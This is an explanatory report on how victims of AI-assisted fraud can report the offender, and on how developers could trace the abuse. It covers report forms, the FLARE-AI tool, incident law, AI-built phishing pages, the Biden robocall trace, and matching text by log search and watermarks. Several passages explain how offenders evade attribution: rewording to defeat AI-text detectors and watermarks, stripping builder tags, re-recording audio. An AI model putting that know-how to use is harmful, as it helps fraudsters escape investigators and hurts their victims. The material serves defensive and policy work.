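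### Large members and little outside scrutiny

A fair objection is that exchanges like the GSE give the largest platforms too much influence. Google helped found the GSE, helps fund it, and both supplies and receives signals. Sources decide who sees their data, so a new AI company might join and still miss the most useful signals. Aspen found that some exchanges charge tiered fees or require members to have their own analysts, which a small developer may not be able to afford.

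Supporters can reply that the largest platforms receive the most reports, so an exchange without them would have little to offer. An exchange may also help small developers. WhatsApp had a contact at OpenAI, but may not have one at a start-up with five employees. This is a good argument for an exchange with open membership and affordable fees, but it is much weaker if the large members share their best signals only with each other.

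Outsiders also have little opportunity to check whether the signals are accurate. If an exchange wrongly lists a florist's email address and an AI developer closes the florist's account because of it, the florist may never learn why. The GSE's system for correcting mistakes is for trusted users, a group that doesn't include the florist.

Even the outside research relies heavily on the exchanges. Aspen's comparison of their services uses the providers' own survey answers. Zelle and Plaid, which helped fund the task force behind the work, are connected with three of the twelve services. Aspen nevertheless reported that the industry has no standard way to measure results and that some companies join an exchange but never contribute or respond to requests, partly because of legal worries. People it consulted also said companies do too little with the reports consumers make by marking texts as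 junk.

There are good reasons to keep individual signals private. They can contain personal data, publishing them would warn offenders, and companies might share nothing if they could not control who received it. These reasons don't apply to yearly totals, so the GSE could publish how many signals led to action, how quickly they did, how many proved wrong, and how many originally came from victims. It could also let outsiders challenge a listing and have staff check the evidence, so that an offender would learn nothing about who had reported them.

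## FLARE-AI and the developers' own report forms

Victims can also report directly to an AI developer, without waiting for a bank, platform or exchange to pass on their report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept reports from non-customers. Their forms work best for someone who can open the harmful content on the developer's own service or make the model produce it again, and Paul can't do either.

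### What the developers ask for

OpenAI's *Report Content* is a web form for reporting illegal content and breaches of the company's rules. OpenAI asks for web addresses that lead directly to the content "where available". It asks anyone who thinks the content is illegal to explain why and, if possible, name the law. Reporters must attest that their information is truthful, accurate and complete. OpenAI acknowledges the report and keeps it confidential. If OpenAI takes action, it tells the content's owner.

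These questions suit content that OpenAI hosts. ChatGPT users can publish a conversation as a shared link, or build a custom version of the chatbot (a "GPT") for others to use. If Clara had sent Paul to a GPT posing as an investment adviser, he could have pasted its address into the form or reported it from inside ChatGPT, which has report buttons for conversations, shared links, GPTs and advertisements. But the worker copied Clara's letters out of a private conversation, so Paul has no link to them. He can leave the link box empty and describe the letters elsewhere on the form, though OpenAI warns that it may not be able to act without enough information.

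Anthropic's forms have the same limitation. According to Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, members of the public can report content that another user has shared publicly or that they received from Claude. People can email the company about safety issues, but it asks for enough detail to replicate them. A researcher who has found a way around Claude's safeguards can provide that detail, but Paul can't because he has never seen the worker's prompts. After a warning, Anthropic may stop processing notices from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. That gives it some protection against complaints for hire without excluding first-time reporters.

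Google pays researchers who find certain security flaws in its AI products, but directs complaints about content to other channels. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* states that submitting a report gives the company access to "your input and output", which assumes that the person reporting was using the model.

The police have a more direct route. Anthropic's *Point of Contact for Authorities and Regulators* gives an email address, reserved for government bodies, for requesting information. An officer investigating Paul's case could write to it, but his bank could not, even though banks hear from far more fraud victims than the police do.

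### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI, short for Flaw Reporting for AI, is an open-source website that aims to connect these separate systems. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems from AI developers, security organisations and public databases before building it. Their paper, *FLARE-AI*, appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

The systems had little in common. The shortest, an OpenAI form for security researchers, had 7 fields, and the longest, from the American research organisation MITRE, had 53. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations. OpenAI's public content form, probably the most obvious one for a member of the public, had neither feature. A victim who reported a scam there would have to contact every other developer separately.

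The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Developers said they often needed to know the model's version as well as its name, and whether the person had used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both groups by showing people only the questions that apply to them. It first asks whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If the case involves such material, the site directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even submitting the evidence could be illegal. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. A full report can have up to 30 fields, of which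 six are required: a reporter identifier, the AI system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of harm and the time. Contact details are optional.

The software turns the answers into a file that other organisations' systems can read, and suggests recipients. If the reporter has named a model, the suggestions include its developer. The reporter can accept the suggestions, choose other recipients from a list of dozens, or just download the file.

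*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced the site on 1 July 2026. The site was still a demo and could deliver reports to only a few organisations. For the rest, it produced a list of suggested recipients and a file that the reporter could send to them.

One of the connections was to a reporting platform run by security specialists at Carnegie Mellon University. They review each report and, if it warrants action, contact the affected companies, according to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. More recipients may have joined since July. Longpre and colleagues left it to future research to measure whether the site increases reporting or leads to faster action.

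### Paul fills in the form

Suppose Paul reads that scammers use chatbots, suspects that one wrote Clara's letters, and opens FLARE-AI.

| Question | Required field? | Paul's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has harm already occurred? | Opening question | Yes |
| Could someone with bad intent use the flaw? | Opening question | Yes, if there is a flaw |
| Which AI system was it? | Yes | "Unknown" |
| What type of flaw was it? | Yes | He can only guess |
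| What happened? | Yes | A full account of the six weeks |
| What kind of harm did it cause? | Yes | The loss of £18,000, and distress |
| When did it happen? | Yes | The dates of the messages, but not of the worker's sessions |
| Which session produced the output? | No | Only the worker could know |
| How can someone reproduce it? | No | He has never seen the prompts |
| Is there any supporting evidence? | No | Clara's messages and photos, and the trading site's address |

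Paul can submit this report. The "unknown" option exists because experts pointed out that an earlier version forced people to select a model even if they didn't know which one was involved. But the site uses the model's name to choose a developer, so it can't choose one for Paul. He could select every developer himself, but that would send six weeks of intimate messages to many companies, most of which have no connection to the scam.

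The session identifier would be the most useful clue, because a developer could use it to go straight to the right record in its logs. Several developers asked for a way to generate a link to the session automatically. That would work well for customers reporting their own conversations, but in a fraud the only customer is the offender, so the victim couldn't generate the link.

FLARE-AI also doesn't store reports centrally. This protects reporters and avoids creating a collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal. But if ten of Clara's victims each filed a report, FLARE-AI could not link the reports through her phone number, as WhatsApp could. A recipient could link them only if it received several and compared them.

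### A flaw in the model or a crime by its user

Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and an incident as a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Paul's loss is an incident, so FLARE-AI accepts a report of it, but the model may not have had a flaw. If the worker asked for a warm letter in good English and the model wrote one, it did what would be proper for any other customer.

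FLARE-AI grew out of work on flaws that researchers find. In 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed a standard report in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. It would name the system, describe the flaw, explain how to reproduce it and state how often it appears when someone repeats the relevant prompts. If a researcher finds that a certain string of characters makes a chatbot write malware in 60 of 100 attempts, the developer can repeat the test, change the model and check whether the number falls. Other developers can try the same string, because flaws in one model often exist in others.

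None of this would help with Paul's report, because the developer has nothing to reproduce. It needs evidence about the offender instead, so that it can find and close the worker's account.

Some of the security researchers consulted for FLARE-AI worried that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software to detect them. A fiftieth report of a flaw probably adds little once the developer can reproduce it, but the fiftieth victim of a scam may have a message, phone number or bank account that nobody else has reported.

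Sometimes a victim's complaint does reveal a flaw. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists a case in which Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled people to take over well-known Instagram accounts. The victims were the account owners, who knew which company to contact. Their complaints could have helped Meta find the problem even if none of them knew how the bot worked.

FLARE-AI is open to everyone, explains its technical terms and lets people skip what they don't know. But there is little evidence of how well it works for fraud victims. The experts came mainly from AI companies, universities, security groups and incident databases, and none came from a bank, phone network or police force. In the user tests, security researchers reported flaws they had already found.

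The form could probably be adapted by adding an opening question about whether the reporter was using the AI system when the problem occurred. People who answered no could skip the questions about flaws and give the offender's phone numbers, web addresses and bank accounts instead. Because the code is open source, a bank or victims' charity could build this version itself.

### What incident databases add

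Incident databases collect cases across many companies, so developers can use them to find patterns that no single company's records contain. The AI Incident Database added 148 cases between May and July 2026. Atherton, who compiled the roundup for those months, classed 27 of the cases as scams, impersonation or fraud, the largest group. Scams were also the largest group in the previous three months, with 22 of the 109 new cases counted in Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of May 2026.

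The earlier batch included fake medical advertisements from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. The scammers had apparently used AI to show well-known doctors, journalists and other public figures endorsing creams and pills. A developer that knew only the American version of this scam, which uses famous actors and billionaires, could use these cases to test whether its safeguards also protect a cardiologist who is well known only in Albania.

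The database is much weaker as an early signal. It relies on published reports, mostly news stories, so a case usually has to interest a journalist before an editor can add it. Paul's story might appear in a local newspaper months after his loss, or not at all. Of the first 25 scams in the later batch, 24 have dates. Fifteen of those took place before May 2026, including eight that took place more than six months before. But the database is sometimes fast. By the end of July, it had added a scam dated 3 July in which someone impersonated Dubai's crown prince to defraud a Filipino domestic worker.

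The number of cases also depends on where the editors look. Atherton searched Kosovo's media for older incidents, which produced a large cluster in the later batch. He warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which classifies the database's cases by severity, also warns of sampling bias from voluntary reporting. If a developer ranked countries or types of fraud by these numbers, the ranking would partly reflect where the editors had recently looked.

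The entries rarely identify a particular developer. None of the first 25 scam titles names a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and most describe a video or voice only as "purportedly" made with AI. When an entry names a model, the information may have come from the developer, as with the recruitment fraud that Anthropic uncovered.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how they can comply. These developers must report incidents whether or not they sign the code. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

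The code does require signatories to look for evidence outside their own systems, in sources such as police reports, news stories, social media and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users and other third parties to report serious incidents, by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". That wording covers victims like Paul, but it doesn't clearly require a company to create a channel for them.

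Developers also have a practical reason to want victims' reports. Their first report to the AI Office must describe, as far as they know, the harm, the victim or affected group, and the chain of events. In a fraud case, they may know very little about these unless a victim or another company tells them.

A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to property or to someone's physical or mental health. This period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough to require a report. A complaint from Paul that names no model would probably not start this period.

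It is unclear whether ordinary fraud counts as serious harm to property. The code sets no minimum loss, and the law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the code leaves its reporting criteria open. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not the separate duty for general-purpose models.

A single ordinary fraud probably falls below the threshold. Losing £18,000 may be very serious for Paul, but a duty to report every such loss could produce thousands of reports a year about crimes in which a model played a small part. A network like the one in Poipet, which may have contacted hundreds of targets, is more likely to qualify, and the code allows companies to combine similar incidents in one report. A fraud that led to a victim's death or serious mental illness could also qualify, whatever the amount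 stolen.

### A public reporting portal in California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) goes further by requiring the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from both developers and the public. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to the reporting portal, where people can report confidentially. They must give the date, briefly describe the incident, explain why it qualifies, and say whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

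Ordinary fraud does not count as a critical safety incident under the law, which recognises four kinds. Two are theft of model weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) and loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury. Another is a model deceiving its developer. The fourth is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes "theft by false pretense", a legal term for obtaining property by deception. But a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn in property damage or loss. For theft by false pretense, the model must also have acted without meaningful human oversight.

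Losses from all the AI-related complaints that the FBI recorded in 2025 came to nearly $893m, which would fall short of $1bn even if a single incident had caused them all. Paul's case also fails the oversight test, because a worker read and sent every message.

The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. It may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law has no provision for passing them to the developer whose model was involved. When developers release a new frontier model (one trained with a very large amount of computing power), they must publish a way for people to contact them, but the law does not require them to investigate what people send.

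These limits make sense for a law about disasters. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven features that distinguish reporting systems, including their purpose, who sends and receives reports, and what happens afterwards. California's system mainly lets developers warn the government about rare, extreme events. Fraud victims need one that sends information about common crimes to developers. Simply lowering the $1bn threshold would send many more reports to an emergency agency that cannot search a developer's logs.

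New York's RAISE Act also focuses on severe harm from frontier models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this focus leaves out too much, partly because developers cannot observe incidents involving models that other people download and run. They recommend collecting reports from companies throughout the supply chain and making reporting cheaper. For fraud, this could include businesses that host downloaded models for paying customers, and their account records could help identify an offender. The approach would not help with a scammer who runs a model on a home computer.

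## AI-built phishing pages and the Biden robocall: reports that point to the maker

Some businesses that run models for paying customers also publish what the models make. AI website builders are the clearest example. A customer describes a site in ordinary language, the builder writes the code, and the site can go online immediately at an address belonging to the builder. If the site turns out to be a fake bank, anyone can see from the address which company to contact, even if they don't suspect that AI was involved. That company has the offender's account and prompts.

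### What a web address can show

Lovable and Vercel's v0 are two widely used builders. Free Lovable sites have addresses ending in lovable.app, and v0 sites can use vercel.app. Lovable asks people who report a fraudulent site to email its address, a description and any evidence, such as a screenshot. A good phishing report already contains this, so a bank or phone network could forward the reports it receives without asking victims for more information.

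If the trading site that took Paul's £18,000 had been on lovable.app, Lovable's staff could have used his complaint to find the project and the customer behind it. They might then have found evidence not visible on the page, such as a prompt asking for balances that rise whatever the market does. The complaint would not have led them to the chatbot account used to write Clara's letters.

A page's address shows who hosts it, but not whether AI made it. According to Kaseya's *The Vercel incident and the phishing campaigns already hiding in plain sight*, anyone with a Vercel account can use a free vercel.app address. The security company Aikido found 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and small apps. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Hackers used Hugging Face's AI site builder to create fake Microsoft login* that Hugging Face's builder, DeepSite, had made 29 of them.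 The other 13 may have come from another tool or been written by hand. The difference doesn't matter for a takedown, but if Hugging Face attributed all 42 to DeepSite, it would overstate the number of phishing pages its builder made by 45%.

The builder is also often a different company from the model's developer. According to *Steal Smarter, Not Harder* (DeHarty, 2026), DeepSite can use several models, including Gemini and GPT. A report to the builder may therefore never reach Google or OpenAI, and neither could easily tell the builder's customers apart without the builder's help.

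Finally, the victim has to report the right address. Proofpoint's *Cybercriminals Abuse AI Website Creation App For Phishing* describes a February 2025 campaign that sent hundreds of thousands of emails linking to Lovable pages. Those pages showed a simple maths puzzle and then sent visitors to a fake Microsoft login page. A victim who reported only the login page's address might have given investigators no sign that Lovable was involved, whereas the original email contained the Lovable link.

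### How much abuse the builders host

In July 2025, Okta, which provides login systems, reported that people were using the AI tool v0 to copy the login pages of several brands. Okta told Axios that it had not previously seen criminals use generative AI to build the phishing site itself (*Hackers abuse generative AI tool to create phishing sites in 30 seconds*, 2025). It did not say how many pages it had found.

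Other security companies have published numbers. In *VibeScams*, Rubín, Kramár and Zíka (2025) counted sites blocked by Gen, which makes Norton antivirus software. Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* gives figures for two unnamed builders or hosts. Trend Micro counted sites with fake captchas, the tests meant to tell people from bots.

| Source | What the company counted | Result |
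|---|---|---|
| Proofpoint | Malicious Lovable addresses in emails | Tens of thousands a month from February 2025 |
| Rubín and colleagues | Malicious sites from AI builders | About 140,000 from January to August 2025 |
| Netcraft | Reports to one platform | Under 250 in January 2025, over 4,000 in October |
| Netcraft | Attacks using AI tools on another platform | About 10 a month at first, over 1,500 in March 2026 |
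| Trend Micro | Fake captcha sites found in 2025 | 52 on vercel.app, 43 on lovable.app |

These numbers can't be added together or used to rank the builders. One site can have many addresses and attract many reports, and each reporting company sees only its own customers' traffic. Gen's total may include pages made without AI, because its examples come partly from Webflow and Squarespace, where people can also build sites by hand. The reporting companies all sell protection against online threats, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

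The upward trend is more convincing than any single total. *Phishing Landscape 2026*, by Strutt and Piscitello, used a different measure, the number of phishing attacks hosted on free or cheap web accounts, and also found growth. It listed AI tools such as v0 among the attractions for phishers.

### What the builders did about it

Some of the findings that Proofpoint sent to Lovable matched a group of phishing sites that Lovable's staff had already discovered, and others were new. Lovable took down one group of hundreds of domains the same week. *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (De la Hoz, 2025) reports that Vercel restricted access to the pages Okta had identified and worked with Okta on ways to report more, but it does not say how long this took. Aikido reported the Hugging Face pages on 16 October 2026, and all of them were paused or offline by 29 October, according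 to *Reputation Radar #22* (2026).

An ordinary phishing attack lasts less than a day on average, so a response within a week or two is too slow for most victims. Netcraft reports a faster median time of 33 minutes for its own takedowns, although that figure covers phishing in general, not only AI-built pages.

A slower report can still help an AI website builder prevent the next attack. Proofpoint found a fake UPS site, made with Lovable, that collected card details. Any other Lovable user could copy its design and adapt it with a prompt. Lovable removed the site. A builder should be able to use its own records to find every copy of such a design, which a bank or browser company could not do from one web address. The builder should not assume that the original designer is guilty, because offenders can copy honest customers' sites in the same way.

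Lovable also began to look for fraud before anyone reported it. In July 2025 it introduced checks on prompts as customers write them and a daily scan of published sites. A month later it was blocking about 1,000 projects a day, and its staff had taken down more than 300 sites in two weeks, according to Andriushchenko (2025), in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security*. The automatic checks therefore stopped nearly fifty projects for every site that staff removed. This ratio may overstate what the checks achieved, since one person may try many times, and Andriushchenko does not say how many of the blocked projects were harmless. An outside security company, Guardio, also scans every new site for Lovable.

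Reports remain necessary because such checks miss some abuse. Netcraft's staff easily got builders to produce working copies of a postal company's site and a streaming service's site, though they never published them. Closing an account may not achieve much either, because some builders require only an email address and an offender can open another account within minutes.

### The phone trail behind the Biden robocall

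On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received automated calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote. According to the US Federal Communications Commission, the calls displayed the number of a local political operative who knew nothing about them. A voter who reported only that number would have pointed investigators to the wrong person.

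Investigators could still trace the calls, because phone companies keep records of where each call came from. They ask the company that delivered the call which company passed it on, then ask that company the same question, and continue until they reach the provider where the call entered the network. That provider can identify its customer. In the United States, the Industry Traceback Group, run by the phone industry, coordinates these requests, and the FCC named it as a partner in this investigation. A voter could help by reporting when the call arrived and on which number, without knowing who had made it or whether the voice was real.

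The provider was Lingo Telecom. Its traffic came through Life Corp., which was working for Voice Broadcasting Corp. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired Voice Broadcasting to send the calls, according to the FCC. In February, the FCC and New Hampshire's attorney general ordered Lingo to stop carrying the suspicious traffic.

American providers attach a digital signature to calls to show how thoroughly they have checked the displayed number. Lingo gave these calls the highest rating, which made other companies less likely to notice that the number was false. But the rating did not hide the calls' route, and the signature identifies the company that signed.

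Kramer admitted to NBC News that he was behind the calls and claimed he wanted to prompt stricter regulation, according to RCR Wireless' *Settlement includes “historic” compliance plan, FCC says* (2024). According to the law firm Perkins Coie, he had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals for the Democratic nomination, but said Phillips knew nothing about the scheme.

In May the FCC proposed a $2m fine for Lingo, which settled for $1m in August. On 26 September the FCC fined Kramer $6m under the Truth in Caller ID Act, as Inside Global Tech (2024) reported. That law concerns false caller information, so the FCC could punish Kramer without knowing which software produced the voice. New Hampshire also brought criminal charges against Kramer, who did not dispute that he had arranged the calls, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

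Lingo's settlement should make future calls easier to trace. Telecompetitor reports that the company agreed to check its customers' identities against independent records and to accept calls only from companies that respond to tracing requests. The second condition matters because a trace fails if one company in the chain doesn't respond.

### The audio trail to ElevenLabs

Meanwhile, Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic voices, compared the recording with the output of more than a hundred speech generators. Within days, it concluded with over 99% confidence that the voice came from ElevenLabs, whose software can read any text aloud in a cloned voice. On 26 January, Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible.

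The best confirmation came in late February, when a New Orleans magician told NBC News that Kramer had paid him to make the recording and that he had used ElevenLabs. The four main links in the case are supported by very different evidence.

| Link | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The calls to Lingo | Phone companies' records | Strong |
| Lingo to Kramer | A chain of business customers, then Kramer's admission | Very strong |
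| The recording to ElevenLabs | Pindrop's analysis, then the magician's account | Probable in January, strong by late February |
| The recording to one account | Bloomberg's report of the suspension | Plausible, but ElevenLabs' evidence is not public |

Tracing the calls led to Kramer, who had ordered them, while tracing the audio led towards the man who made the recording. Suspending an ElevenLabs account would not have stopped Kramer, who could have paid somebody else to make another recording. Lingo could also have cut off the calls without ElevenLabs learning that a customer had imitated the president. A phone company that traces a call with a synthetic voice should therefore give the caller's details to the police and also send the recording to AI voice companies.

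Few victims of voice cloning would receive this much help. The imitation of a president during an election attracted journalists, regulators and specialists, and voters had recordings to give them. Someone who receives a call from a "grandson" asking for bail money probably has no recording for ElevenLabs to examine, though the phone company may be able to trace the call.

### Checking a reported clip

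Since 2023, ElevenLabs has offered a public checker that estimates how likely it is that an uploaded audio clip was made with ElevenLabs' tools. A low score doesn't show that the voice is real, because another company's software may have produced it. The checker is also less reliable when someone has edited or compressed the clip.

Pindrop's 99% is its confidence in one result, not an error rate. To find an error rate, a company has to test its checker on many clips of known origin, including clips that have gone through phone lines and messaging apps. It then needs to publish how many of its own clips the checker misses and how many other clips the checker wrongly attributes to the company.

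Even a low false-match rate can produce many wrong matches when most of the reported clips come from somewhere else. Suppose a voice company receives 10,000 clips, of which it made 200. If its checker flags 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 180 clips correctly and 98 incorrectly, so the company didn't make about 35% of the flagged clips. If poor recordings meant the checker caught only 50% of the company's clips, it would flag 100 correctly and still flag 98 incorrectly.

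A match from a checker is therefore a good reason for a company to search its own records, but not to suspend a customer. The match also identifies only the company, so staff would need to match the clip to a particular customer's output to find the account.

### When the page moves or someone re-records the clip

An offender can quite easily remove the builder's name from a web address. Lovable's paying customers can use their own domains while Lovable continues to host their sites. Checking where such a site is hosted may still identify Lovable. The site is much harder to trace to the builder if the offender downloads the design and puts it on another server, which Rubín and colleagues found many builders allow.

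Phishing pages sometimes contain traces of the AI tool that built them. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) describes a copy of the company's own website on an unrelated domain. A tag in the code showed that the AI website builder v0 had made it. KELA's *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a fake government site where the offender had forgotten to replace the default browser icon. Netcraft found pages that still contained parts of the AI conversation, including the model's warnings about phishing.

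Offenders can delete all of these once they know about them. A tag or icon may also identify the tool but not the customer, so the builder would have to search its saved projects for the same page. There may be no records to search if the offender used one of the public copies of v0 that De la Hoz found on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

Re-recording a voice clip doesn't affect the phone trail, because phone companies trace the call rather than the sound. If Kramer had instead posted the recording anonymously on social media, there would have been no call to trace, and investigators would have needed the platform's account records.

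Clues in audio are easier to destroy. Playing a clip through a speaker and recording it again adds noise and removes some of the fine detail that analysts use to recognise a speech generator. This doesn't always hide the source, since phone lines also remove much of the detail in a voice and Pindrop still linked the Biden recording to ElevenLabs. The words also usually remain intelligible, so if a customer typed the script, the company could transcribe the reported clip and search its session logs for the same sentences.

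## Matching reported text to a developer's stored outputs

Clara's letters are already text, so a developer could search its session logs for the same words or the same meaning without transcribing anything. It could also test the letters for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that some models leave in their choice of words, or guess the model from the writing style. Only the log search can identify an account, but watermarks and style can help Paul's bank or the police work out which developer to ask.

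### Searching for the same words

The simplest search is for an exact copy. If a worker pastes a chatbot's answer into a dating site unchanged, a long run of words from the letter should appear in a stored output. Two customers are very unlikely to have received the same unusual thirty-word sentence, though thousands may have received a common greeting such as "Good morning, I hope you slept well".

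Even a long exact match can mislead if the passage comes from the model's training data. A famous poem in one of Clara's letters, for example, could match the sessions of students and wedding guests. Krishna, Song and colleagues note in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) that models sometimes reproduce such passages, and they suggest checking whether the matched text also appears in the training data.

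The logs also contain sessions from people who received the scam. If another of Clara's targets pasted the same letter into the chatbot and asked whether to trust it, the chatbot may have quoted the letter in its answer. The developer can rule out any session that took place after Paul received the letter, but an earlier target's session could still look like the source.

Paul's own messages may be better search terms than Clara's. The worker pasted some of them into the chatbot to get a reply, so the developer may have them as inputs. Hardly anyone except Paul and the people defrauding him had a reason to enter them.

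### Searching for the same meaning

An exact search is much weaker if the worker rewrites the letter. Krishna and colleagues trained a model called DIPPER to reword whole paragraphs while keeping their meaning, and its rewording defeated several programs for detecting AI text. The researchers then tested a defence that only the developer can use, which is to store every output and search for the one closest to the suspect text.

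One version of the search turns each text into an embedding, the kind of number list that Clio uses to group conversations. If y′ is the embedding of the reported text and yᵢ is the embedding of stored output i, then:

score = the largest value, over all i, of (y′ · yᵢ) ÷ (|y′| |yᵢ|)

An exact copy scores 1. The developer counts the text as a match if its score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more reworded texts but also produces more false matches. The other version used BM25, an older search-engine method that gives more weight to rare words, and it consistently worked better.

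With 15 million stored outputs, the BM25 search found 97.3% of reworded passages in the style of books and 80.4% of those in the style of Wikipedia. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of human-written passages matched by mistake. With one million outputs, the search found 98.3% and 90.0%, so a larger log makes matching harder, especially for the Wikipedia-style passages. In a smaller test, the log search found 97.8% of the most heavily reworded answers from one model, while a watermark test found 55.8%.

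The search worked badly on short messages. With only 20 tokens (words or parts of words), it found fewer than 25% of the reworded passages, and its performance began to level off at about 50 tokens, or a little under 40 English words. A standard text message holds 160 characters, or around 30 words, so many of the texts that people forward to 7726 would be too short for a reliable search if someone had reworded them. Short translations are also difficult because there are few ways to translate "I miss you", and many customers will have received the same one.

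Repeated rewording may also defeat the search. According to *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, five rounds of rewording can cut the search's accuracy by 75%, though it is unclear whether the text keeps its meaning. A love letter might also be much less appealing after five rewrites. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026) still lists stored outputs as a possible defence against rewording, but cites earlier research for this.

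The 2023 experiment is good evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence that it would work for romance fraud, because passages from books and encyclopaedias vary far more than love letters do. A search for text similar in meaning to Clara's could find many innocent customers who also wrote that they had never felt this way before. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged that probably only a developer could test the method on billions of outputs.

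### What a perfect record could support

A theoretical paper helps to separate the faults of real logs from problems that even a perfect log would have. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, imagine a ledger, a complete record of every prompt and response that nobody can delete from:

Π = ((x₁, u₁), (x₂, u₂), …)

Here xᵢ is a prompt and uᵢ is the model's response. A rule R selects the passages of each response that count as the developer's. A reported text is attributable to the developer if it is in the combined set:

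R(Π) = R(x₁, u₁) ∪ R(x₂, u₂) ∪ …

To allow for small edits, the developer can also accept any text that differs from a selected passage in at most r places.

A rule that selected everything would attribute the word "hello" to the developer and let anyone add a page of *The Hobbit* to the set by prompting the model to copy it. Song and Shahabi therefore require attribution to be sound, meaning that someone who chooses a text before the ledger begins and then sends the model many prompts has only a negligible chance of getting that text into the set. A sound rule must rarely select a passage that the model was very likely to produce from the prompt it was given, which excludes both common phrases and copied text.

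This standard is right for deciding whether a model wrote something, but too strict for finding an offender. If the worker pastes in a finished letter and asks the chatbot to correct two commas, the output is almost entirely predictable from the prompt. A sound rule would reject the match, even though the session would lead the developer to the worker. A developer should search all its stored outputs when looking for sessions, and apply the stricter rule before saying publicly that its model wrote a letter.

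Planted text is also less dangerous in a fraud inquiry than in a dispute about authorship. Someone who makes a model copy Clara's letter puts the text in their own session, so they cannot frame another customer this way.

No developer has a complete record of its models' outputs. Song and Shahabi point out that storing every conversation creates legal risks if private data leaks, and that some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record. They see watermarking as a substitute that uses a fixed secret key instead of stored conversations.

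### Watermarks in word choice

A model writes one token at a time and often has several equally good candidates. After "I can't stop thinking about your", the next word might be "smile" or "eyes", and a random number normally determines which. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Readers notice no difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices match it better than they would by chance.

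An older scheme is easier to show with numbers. The key divides the candidates for each token into a green list and a red list, and the model favours the green one. Suppose that half the tokens in an unmarked text are green by chance. If a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the test calculates:

z = (g − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

This is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds chance. A threshold of 2.33 would wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked texts. The figures below are invented and assume that the model chooses green 65% of the time.

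| Text | Tokens | Green by chance | Green on average with the watermark | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long letter | 200 | 100 | 130 | 4.2 |
| One text message | 40 | 20 | 26 | 1.9 |
| The letter after someone changes a quarter of the tokens | 200 | 100 | 107 | 1.0 |
| Six weeks of messages, half of them by the model | 1,200 | 600 | 690 | 5.2 |

The text message has the same proportion of green tokens as the letter, but it is too short to pass the threshold. Editing can spoil most of the checks even when most of the tokens are unchanged. Suppose the green list for each token depends on the four tokens before it. Changing any of these five tokens spoils the check, so if someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24% (0.75⁵) of the checks still work.

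Detection of OpenAI's watermark drops similarly. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's test catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after a quarter of the words change.

Paul has an advantage over someone who forwards a single text, because a tester can combine all the messages Paul received. In the last row, the evidence is still strong even though a person wrote half of the messages. In practice, the worker would also have edited some of the model's messages, which would weaken the evidence.

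### Who uses text watermarks now

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) listed a text watermark for Google but none for OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies later added one because of the EU's AI Act, which has required AI-generated content to be marked since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) introduced a voluntary code on how to comply.

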